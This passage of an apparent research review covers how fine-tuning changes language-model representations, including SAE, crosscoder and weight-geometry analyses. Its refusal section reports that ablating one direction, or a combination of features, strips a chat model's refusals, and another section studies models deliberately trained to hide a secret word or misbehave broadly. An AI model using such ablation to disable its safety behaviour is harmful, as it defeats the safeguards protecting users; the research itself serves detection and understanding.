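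Each sequence in this language begins as one of 24 symbols. The symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six equally likely expansions, like six ways of saying the same thing. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the tokens always determine the symbols that produced them. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise. Luo and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in these sequences.

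For fine-tuning, they deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol at every level and continued training the model on sequences that used only the rest. This gave the model nothing new to learn, and the loss contained no special penalty for the deleted expansions.

To measure behaviour, they generated thousands of sequences from the model at each checkpoint, worked out which rules had produced each one, and counted how many of those rules had been deleted. To measure representations, they took a sequence made with kept rules and replaced one expansion with a deleted one for the same symbol. If the model still represents the two expansions as synonyms, the similarity between its final-layer vectors before and after the replacement should be close to 1. For comparison, they measured the similarity after replacing the symbol with a different one.

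They checked this with a linear probe that identified a symbol from the model's representations. They trained the probe only on kept rules and tested it on deleted ones, so it could succeed only if the model represented both the same way. They also measured how well the model predicted a token when the earlier part of the sequence used deleted rules and the rest used kept ones.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. The similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1, and the model could still interpret deleted rules when they appeared earlier in a sequence. The similarity and this ability began to decline at about the same time, only after orders of magnitude more training.

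Rules at the lowest level disappeared from the output first. The time it took for rules at level ℓ to disappear grew in proportion to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept per symbol. For k = 3, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because deleting a higher rule changes the next-token probabilities less, which makes the initial gradient smaller. Their argument treats the features as fixed, and a linearised version of the model matched the real model's timing only at the lowest level. It is still unclear why the pattern also holds at higher levels.

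### Why the two times scale differently

Luo and colleagues propose that a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour, while the representations decay because random changes to the weights accumulate. The two causes should respond differently to the learning rate η. The optimizer they used, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient.

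If the gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, the weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. Moving it by D therefore takes

t = D/η

If the push is random, each step is equally likely to be +η or −η. Squaring the sum of t such steps gives t terms equal to η², plus products of different steps. These products are as often negative as positive, so they average to zero. The average squared distance is therefore tη², and the typical distance is η√t. Moving by D now takes

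t = (D/η)²

Halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps a steady push takes to cover a distance D and quadruples the number random movement takes. For example, if D is 0.01 and η is 0.0001, a steady push takes 100 steps and random movement takes about 10,000. If η is 0.00005, they take 200 and about 40,000. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the time between losing the behaviour and losing the representations. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should also give the same suppression with about 29% less random drift.

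Tests of this prediction used learning rates (η) of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The curves for the three rates coincided when deleted rules in the output were plotted against ηt and when representation similarity was plotted against η²t. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their starting values also grew roughly as √t, as expected for random movement.

A second experiment ruled out the possibility that the representations decayed because training kept pushing against the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the highest. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

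### Speeding up and preventing the decay

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can cause the representations to be lost sooner. If each step removes a fraction ηλ of a weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, the weights shrink substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time is shorter than the time random drift would take, weight decay determines when the representations are lost. Halving the learning rate then doubles that time, rather than quadrupling it as it would under random drift.

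Pulling the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning has the opposite effect. A weak pull delayed the decay, and a strong enough one kept the linear probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run. Neither the pull nor weight decay changed the initial suppression, which required only a small movement of the weights. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with new facts, a similar penalty reduced forgetting only by preventing learning. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues' model had nothing new to store.

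### Relearning and prompting the deleted rules

In the same experiments, Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it continue. The model identified the symbol behind the first half but wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules. Someone testing for suppression only with prompts could have concluded that the model had lost the deleted rules, when it could still interpret them.

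They also retrained checkpoints on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules had almost returned to their original frequency. Checkpoints from between the fast suppression and the slow decay relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. Checkpoints from after the decay kept this advantage only at the top level. But relearning began to take longer at checkpoints where the linear probe's accuracy was still close to 100%, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo that first. Slow relearning therefore does not prove erasure. This test used a single random seed.

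### From the grammar to natural language

To see whether the pattern extends to real text, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, and it stopped producing French well before step 100. To test whether it still represented the meaning of French sentences, they compared its vectors for those sentences with its vectors for the same sentences with the middle words shuffled. The two became much more similar only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing the distinction between them.

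The model became worse at using French context and slower to relearn French at about the same point. Before then, relevant French context helped the model as much as relevant English context did, but by the end it helped barely more than unrelated French sentences. A checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when trained on both languages again. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, nearly as long as a model pretrained only on English. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did replacing French with Turkish.

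The safe period was short in this model. At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data. A larger model may keep its representations for longer, but this experiment is a reason not to assume that they always survive ordinary fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so they have not shown that the decay of French follows the square law. When they fine-tuned code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use one formatting style, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

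All these experiments only remove something from the data the model already knows, such as some rules, a language or a style, whereas most fine-tuning also adds something. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones, the model's predictions first got worse, and it then had to relearn that level and those above it. They leave this pattern for future work, and they studied only supervised fine-tuning.

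Luo and colleagues suggest that when a language model's lost abilities return after a new prompt or brief retraining, the model is in the period between suppression and decay. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose model kept its facts but lost the ability to answer with them. The explanation is less certain for unlearning, because methods such as gradient ascent train the model against the removed text, while the decay in the grammar experiment came from noise.

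## Tracking individual features through fine-tuning

Probes and relearning tests can show that a fine-tuned model has kept an ability it no longer displays, but not which parts of its representations changed. To find out, researchers split each representation into features, which are directions that each represent a property of the input, and track them from the base model to the fine-tuned one. A feature might weaken, change direction or respond to different inputs, and each change has a different effect on the layers that use the feature.

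### Reading a fine-tuned model with the base model's features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer with a few thousand coordinates can represent far more features than that, because only a few occur in any one input and their directions can overlap slightly without much confusion. Single coordinates then rarely correspond to single features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features by turning a representation x into a code z, and z back into an approximation x̂:

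z = TopK(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus a constant vector b. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it scores highest.

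To compare two models, a researcher trains the SAE on the base model's representations, freezes it and feeds it the fine-tuned model's. If the fine-tuned model uses something the dictionary lacks, the approximation should get worse. If the fine-tuned model uses the same features on different inputs, the approximation should stay good while the codes change.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six base models of 2 to 9 billion weights with their chat versions, using dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active at a time. Switching the text from pretraining data to conversations increased the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%.

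To test whether the SAEs transferred simply because the two models' representations were alike, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the cosine between the base and chat vectors was below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17% of them. The base model's SAE approximated the chat vector with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of using the base vector itself, so it captured much of the change. Between about 18 and 67 of the 100 active features were the same for both vectors. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features become active instead of creating new ones.

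The method favours that conclusion, because an SAE trained on the base model can describe the chat model only with features learned from the base model. The SAE's dictionary has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so some combination of its features can reproduce almost any vector. A new feature would show up only as a larger error for the same number of active features, and if it had little variance, it would barely change the average error. The overlap figures also need a baseline, since a tiny change in the activations can swap the features just above the TopK cut-off with those just below.

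### Refusal as a test case

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's representations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In the corresponding base models, which don't refuse, harmful prompts already produced vectors with high cosine similarity to this direction, and harmless prompts did not. They concluded that safety training reuses a direction that pretraining created.

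Galichin and colleagues looked for the features behind the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. For the base and chat models separately, they picked the 64 base-SAE features whose activity rose most from harmless to harmful prompts. Only five features were on both lists. For each list, they found the combination of feature directions with non-negative weights that best matched the refusal direction, then removed or added that combination in the chat model.

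| Features picked from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Removing the chat model's combination worked about as well as removing the true direction, which is good causal evidence that existing features contribute to refusal. However, the combination has a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, so it accounts for only 26% of that direction's squared length. That is far more than the roughly 3% that 64 random directions would capture, but the other 74% could consist of many smaller existing features or of something new.

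In both studies, refusal draws on what the base model had, but the studies differ on how much of that already responded to harmful prompts. The overlap between the two lists may be small partly because the prompts were formatted differently. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's vector from the end of its chat template and the base model's from a line break after the plain instruction. Running the chat model on the plain format as well would separate the effect of training from that of formatting.

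### Hidden change or a sensitive code

SAE codes can change much more than the representations they describe. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The paper compares each fine-tuned model with the starting model, using both the raw vectors and the codes from an SAE with 262,144 features. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training.

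| Training data | Raw, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw geometry masks substantial change in meaning, but a cosine of 0.96 does not indicate especially stable geometry. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by √(2 − 2×0.96) times their length, or 28%. The raw cosine also includes any offset that all the vectors share, whereas the SAE subtracts a constant vector before it computes the code.

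The SAE's threshold can enlarge the remaining difference. These SAEs keep a feature's score only if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise set it to zero. Suppose two features both have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their scores from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1). The cosine between these pairs is 0.98, but thresholding turns them into (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), whose cosine is 0. This switch is unimportant if the two features mean nearly the same thing, and such near-duplicates are likely in a dictionary with over 200 features for each of the layer's 1,152 dimensions.

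Chopra has no baseline that separates these possibilities. The simplest would be to move each original vector in a random direction until its cosine with the starting vector was 0.96, then compare the codes. A stricter one would be to add the drift measured at one token to the vector for another, which keeps the directions of the drift but removes its dependence on the input. If the cosine between codes still fell to about 0.56, the SAE would only be magnifying a general shift. If it stayed much higher, the real drift would be changing features in a way that depends on the input. Comparing the approximations x̂ before and after fine-tuning would also help, because they should hardly change when one feature replaces a near-duplicate.

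Chopra also reports that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers most, with 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. The method lists the ten most affected features for each direction of drift it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Measured by the cosine between codes, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than the mathematics and sentence-pair training did.

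### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns from both models at once, so its dictionary doesn't have to favour the base model. It gives each input one code but reconstructs each model's representation with a separate decoder. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe, the equations are

z = TopK(½(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂))

x̂₁ = D₁z and x̂₂ = D₂z

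where 1 marks the base model and 2 the fine-tuned one. Every feature therefore has two decoder vectors, d₁ and d₂, and their relative size indicates which model uses it:

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A feature with decoder lengths of 2 and 2 has R = 0.5 and counts as shared. One with lengths of 0.1 and 1.9 has R = 0.05 and counts as specific to the fine-tuned model. A value near 1 indicates a feature found only in the base model. R doesn't compare the directions of d₁ and d₂, so a shared feature may still have rotated, which can be checked with the cosine between them.

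Galichin and colleagues cite work in which crosscoders found features for tool use and apology that appeared specific to chat models. Such findings depend on R being accurate. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training method can make shared features look new. Early crosscoders kept their codes sparse with an L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's activity multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

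The first is shrinkage. Take an input with a single feature of strength a in one model, and let s be the strength that the crosscoder reconstructs. With a penalty of λ, that model's part of the loss is

(a − s)² + λs

which is lowest at s = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets reconstructed strengths of 2.5 and 0. R is then 0, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, although the true strengths would give 0.12.

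The other error, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into two, one for each model. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this because it is the same in both cases. If every feature has activity 1 and every decoder vector has length 1, the penalty is 1×(1 + 1) = 2 for a shared feature with two decoder vectors and 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features with one vector each.

Minder and colleagues' remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes decoder vectors to shrink. It also discourages splitting a feature, because a split feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

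### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK is less suitable when fine-tuning changes very little. If a developer trains a model on one false fact, the resulting change is rare and small, so it hardly affects the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues argue that frequent shared features then take nearly all the places in the code. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a second loss for the difference between the models:

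‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z′‖²

Here z′ is the code with the shared features, a designated 20% of the total, set to zero, so only the other features can explain the difference. The researchers also had both models answer general prompts, then ran each answer through both models. The effects of fine-tuning are more visible in these answers, and generating them doesn't require the original training data.

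The researchers tested the method on ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some concealed a secret word, and others had been trained on bad examples in a narrow area and then misbehaved more broadly. For each model, the researchers took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and added or subtracted their directions while the model ran. This reliably changed the trained behaviour, and the method outperformed other SAE-based approaches. In a model that had acquired a preference by training on number sequences, one such feature responded to both cats and numbers.

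But the Delta-Crosscoder only matched the best methods that don't use an SAE, and one of those is much simpler. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant offset to a model's representations. Subtracting the base model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and averaging the differences estimates this offset, because changes that vary between inputs partly cancel. Converting the average into token scores with the model's output matrix can show what the training was about.

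CKA and Procrustes distance would miss this offset because they centre the representations. A crosscoder with a separate constant vector for each model can store the offset in those vectors, so the offset might not appear in any feature. Even a readable offset might not cause the new behaviour. In Aleksandrov and colleagues' experiment, for example, the average displacement accounted for very little of the improvement.

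### Evidence for new features

The strongest claim that fine-tuning creates unfamiliar features rests on SAEs trained on the difference between fine-tuned and base vectors. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on general instructions with LoRA matrices of rank 4 to 32. The study trained one such SAE for each rank at each of six layers, then compared its features with those of an existing SAE for the base model. On average, a new feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with its closest match among 16,384 base features.

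The study reports the highest of 16,384 cosines. For a random direction in 3,584 dimensions, that highest cosine averages about 0.067, so the new features matched the base dictionary about as well as random directions would. Prasanth K treats the result as slightly above the 0 expected for random directions, but 0 is the expected cosine for a single random pair. The new features may be entirely new, but the result would look the same if many features in the new SAEs had barely moved from their random starting directions.

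A second result has a similar problem. When Prasanth K passed the differences through the base SAE, the error was larger than the differences. That SAE had learned to reconstruct whole representations, and it adds its constant vector to every output, so it was bound to reconstruct differences badly. Galichin and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving the SAE the fine-tuned model's whole representation.

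*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* uses a compromise called stage-wise model diffing, which takes SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B and continues training them on a version of the model that can process images. Each SAE starts with the base model's features but can adapt to the new model, so the features that change most indicate where fine-tuning had an effect. This reduces the bias towards reuse, although a feature might also change because the SAE is training on different data. If the base model can process the new data, continuing to train the original SAE on the base model with that data would be a suitable control.

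The evidence so far suggests that chat training mainly reuses existing features. Galichin and colleagues also cite studies in which fine-tuning amplified directions already present in the base models, for a misaligned persona and for backtracking during reasoning. None of these results rules out that fine-tuning also adds a few new features with little variance.

### Fading, rotation and misreading

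Fine-tuning can also damage reused features. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe a representation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Further training can change a feature vector's length or direction, and either change can prevent later layers from reading the feature correctly.

Suppose feature 1 has the vector (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1), and a later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product with (1, 0). Three things can go wrong:

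- **Fading.** Feature 1 shrinks to (0.5, 0), so the later layer receives half the signal.
- **Rotation into another feature.** Feature 2 turns to (0.71, 0.71), so the later layer now picks up feature 2 as well.
- **Misreading.** Both features turn by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They are as distinct as before, but the later layer now reads feature 2 with its sign reversed and misses feature 1.

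Masip and colleagues measure how distinctly the network represents feature i by its allocated capacity, where φ stands for a feature vector:

C = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / sum over all j of (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

In the example, feature 1 starts with a capacity of 1. Turning feature 2 towards it lowers this to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If feature 1 also shrinks by half, its capacity falls to 0.33, because the overlapping feature is now relatively stronger. Misreading feature 1 leaves its capacity at 1, and retraining the later layer can fully repair the misreading. Later layers can sometimes undo the damage from lost capacity too, if there are no more features than dimensions, although Masip and colleagues regard it as permanent. After feature 2 turns, for instance, a later layer could isolate feature 1 by reading along (1, −1). With more features than dimensions, no linear reading can isolate every feature.

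They also analysed a simplified model in which training adjusts feature vectors directly. A new task moves a feature's vector only if the feature is active in the task's inputs. Old features are damaged most when they are active but the new task uses them for something different or not at all. Features that are never active receive no gradient, but weight decay still shrinks their vectors. This agrees with the grammar experiments, in which weight decay sped up the loss of unused rules.

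Masip and colleagues tested the framework on a real network by training an image transformer on five tasks in sequence and using a crosscoder to follow the five most important features of each task. The feature vectors got shorter as the network learned later tasks, while the overlap between features stayed fairly stable. They then rebuilt each old task's output layer from the current feature vectors, which should have repaired any misreading. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, and they concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

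They call these results preliminary, and the repair test depends on the crosscoder having found the features the network used. Davari, Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that misreading plays a larger role, at least in their networks, because new probes recovered much of the accuracy that the original output layer had lost. Apparent fading could also be the artefact that Minder and colleagues found, because a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty can shorten a feature's decoder vector even when the feature is still there.

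### Following features through reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on representations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same number and direction across checkpoints, whereas training a separate SAE for each checkpoint would number the features differently each time. Unlike an SAE trained only on the base model, the shared SAE can in principle include features that appear only during training.

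In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with RLVR for 600 steps. At layer 27 of 28, most of the change was in about ten of 12,288 features. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical markup, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

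Du and colleagues then added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model, without any further training.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, this recovers about 80% of the gain from RL, but in these figures it recovers all of it. Either way, the gain is mostly in formatting. The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the features improve mathematical reasoning. In a longer run, 2,000 further steps did raise accuracy with answers accepted in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

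A different set of features did affect the arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 6 percentage points of a 34-point gain. During generation, these features stayed active in the trained model but gradually faded in the starting model, so setting them to a fixed level may not reproduce how the trained model uses them. Aleksandrov and colleagues found a similar result with prompt adaptation, where corrections worked only if they varied with the input.

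The study can't establish whether RL also created new features. Its SAE leaves about 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so a new feature could easily be in the part it misses. Pooling doesn't solve this, because a rare feature found only in the last checkpoints would contribute little to the reconstruction error. Crosscoders have the same problem with narrow fine-tuning. The abstract mentions a synthetic benchmark with known features to test for this, but the paper reports no results from it.

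## The geometry of the weight updates

Researchers can also compare the weights of two models directly. This doesn't require choosing test inputs, which removes one source of error in measuring drift. But the comparison can't show which inputs a change affects.

### What a weight change can do to a representation

The singular value decomposition, used earlier to find the best rotation for Procrustes distance, also applies to a weight matrix W. It writes W as a sum of simple pieces:

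W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

The first piece multiplies the component of an input x along the direction v₁ by the singular value σ₁ and outputs the result along u₁. The other pieces do the same with their own directions and singular values. All the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are all the u's. The pieces are in decreasing order of σ, so the first few contain the principal directions, along which the matrix stretches its inputs most. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero σ.

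Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. For the same input x, the output changes by ΔWx. The length of this change is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of x. If ΔW has rank 16, the changes for all inputs lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace.

Within those limits, the size of the drift depends on the inputs. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate of an input by 3 and the second by 1, and fine-tuning raises the second multiplier to 1.5. Outputs grow by half for inputs along the second axis and stay the same for inputs along the first. The update avoids W's principal direction, but it causes large drift if the inputs mostly vary along the second axis. Later layers can also amplify or cancel a change. The rotations that Ashkboos and colleagues used change almost every weight without affecting the model's output.

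### Intrinsic dimension

One way to find out how much freedom fine-tuning needs is to restrict it. Put all the model's weights into one long vector θ₀, choose a random matrix P with d columns, and train only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that gives nearly the performance of full fine-tuning, usually 90% of it. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), Aghajanyan and colleagues used this measure in 2021 to argue that a pretrained language model needs few trainable parameters to reach that level. The finding led LoRA's developers to hypothesise that their method works because good low-rank updates exist.

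However, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low-rank update. With d = 1, training can move the weights only along one random line, but a random change to a 768-by-768 matrix almost always has rank 768. Unrestricted training also uses many directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights to judge sentence pairs, the updates consistently had an effective rank above 400.

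### Intruder dimensions

LoRA limits the rank of the update, and this can leave a distinctive mark on the weight matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. They count intruder dimensions as follows:

1. Decompose the original and fine-tuned matrices.
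2. Take the ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values.
3. Find each one's highest cosine with any singular vector of the original.
4. Count those whose highest cosine is below ε, then add up the counts for all the model's matrices.

For example, take a matrix that stretches four axes by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and add a rank-one update of strength 10 along the diagonal (½, ½, ½, ½). The strongest direction of the new matrix has a singular value of 12.6, and its cosines with the old axes are 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.43. If ε is 0.6, this direction is an intruder dimension because all four cosines are below ε. The other three directions are not intruder dimensions, because each has a cosine above 0.7 with one of the old axes. In higher dimensions the cosines can be much lower. A vector with equal components along 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.016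 with each.

Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruder dimensions among their top ten singular vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. With LoRA, intruder dimensions appeared in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256. A Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

Intruder dimensions also depend on how LoRA scales its correction and on the learning rate. LoRA multiplies the correction BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer chooses. The results above come from models with α = 2r. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead, RoBERTa had intruder dimensions at high ranks too. Higher learning rates also produced more of them.

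Models with more intruder dimensions tended to forget more. Forgetting is a change in behaviour, measured in the RoBERTa experiments as an increase in loss on pretraining text. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97. For Llama 2 7B, it was 0.59. A higher learning rate or longer training could cause both, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing intruder dimensions directly. They multiplied the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix by a factor λ and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from the fine-tuned model.

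| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Mild shrinking usually reduced forgetting with little effect on the new skill, but strong shrinking at low ranks also damaged that skill. Forgetting increased when the researchers instead shrank a neighbouring singular vector left over from pretraining.

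The experiment shows that intruder dimensions account for some of the forgetting, but not that they account for a disproportionate amount. Shrinking an intruder dimension undoes part of the fine-tuning. The control shrank pretrained directions instead, which damages the original model, so it was bound to look worse. A fairer control would shrink the whole update. If the base model is near a minimum of its pretraining loss, forgetting grows with the square of the update's size, so shrinking all of ΔW by 18% would remove about a third of the forgetting.

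Full fine-tuning produces almost no intruder dimensions, yet it generally caused more forgetting than LoRA after training on one task, so intruder dimensions also can't explain that difference. LoRA caused more forgetting when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged the LoRA correction into the weights after each. They retrained the classification head for each task before testing the model on that task, so the test measured what the representations still supported. The LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, with the greatest losses at low ranks, and each new task added more intruder dimensions.

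### Weights that appear not to change

RLVR leaves many of a model's stored weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned checkpoints with the models they started from. Between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In the paper's closest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematics scores, 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after RLVR and 18.8% after SFT.

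Rounding accounts for much of this. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Changes smaller than half that gap are rounded away. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes.

Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 in their own full-parameter runs. By the arithmetic Luo and colleagues used for suppression and decay, the stored value of this weight would change after about 60 steps of steady pushing or about 3,700 steps of random movement. At ten times the learning rate, it would change after about 6 or 37 steps, respectively. A difference in learning rate alone could therefore produce a large difference in the share of unchanged weights.

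When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to test the role of rounding, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor*, which found that the sparsity mostly disappears when weights are stored with 32 bits. They conclude that sparsity is a side effect of a more basic bias in where RLVR makes its larger changes.

As evidence for this bias, they compared five RLVR versions of one 1.5-billion-weight model, trained with different data and algorithms. For each pair of versions, they took the weights that had changed in at least one and calculated the share that had changed in both. In the layer they report, this share averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with the 37% to 47% expected if each run had changed weights at random. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

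The random baseline is too easy to beat because it doesn't account for the size of the weights. Small weights have smaller rounding gaps, so the same small weights tend to change visibly in every run from one base model, even if the underlying updates have nothing in common. A better baseline would come from adding random updates of realistic size to the base weights, rounding the results and measuring the overlap.

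### Off-principal updates

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether RLVR avoids the principal directions of the weight matrices. They approximated each original matrix using its first few singular components and called the positions with the largest values in the approximation principal weights. RLVR changed fewer principal weights and more low-magnitude weights than expected by chance. Rounding is again an alternative explanation, because principal weights tend to be larger. The published group sizes in one experiment imply that about 48% of principal weights were also in the low-magnitude group, compared with 69% of other weights.

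They also used principal angles to measure how far the main singular directions had turned. These directions and their singular values barely changed under RLVR but changed much more under SFT. This measurement doesn't depend on counting rounded weights, but a smaller update will usually turn the main directions less, whatever its direction. Showing that RLVR avoids the main directions would require comparing its updates with SFT updates or random updates of the same size.

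Zhu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by freezing part of the model. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with RLVR for 320 steps and averaged its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The average was 57.4% with every weight trainable, 55.4% with only the non-principal half trainable, and 53.8% with only the principal half trainable. After 500 steps, training the non-principal half was still 1.5 points better than training the principal half. The gap is small, and rounding may contribute to it by hiding more of the changes to large weights.

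PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in RLVR, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. This fits the view that RLVR mainly changes weights outside the principal directions, but the collapses may also have happened because PiSSA starts with larger matrices, which may need a lower learning rate.

### What the theory proves

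Zhu and colleagues explain their results in three parts, which they call gates. First, each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers this step away from the principal directions. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes.

The mathematics covers the size of a single step. Suppose the KL divergence between the new and old output probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most K. Suppose also that the outputs have a sensitivity of at least μ to every direction in which the weights move. For small K, the size of the update is then at most about √(2K/μ). A theorem from 1972 limits how far such an update can turn the first k singular directions:

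sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Here θ is the largest principal angle, and ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.1 and the gap between the two singular values is 1, the directions can turn by at most 5.7 degrees. No singular value can change by more than 0.1.

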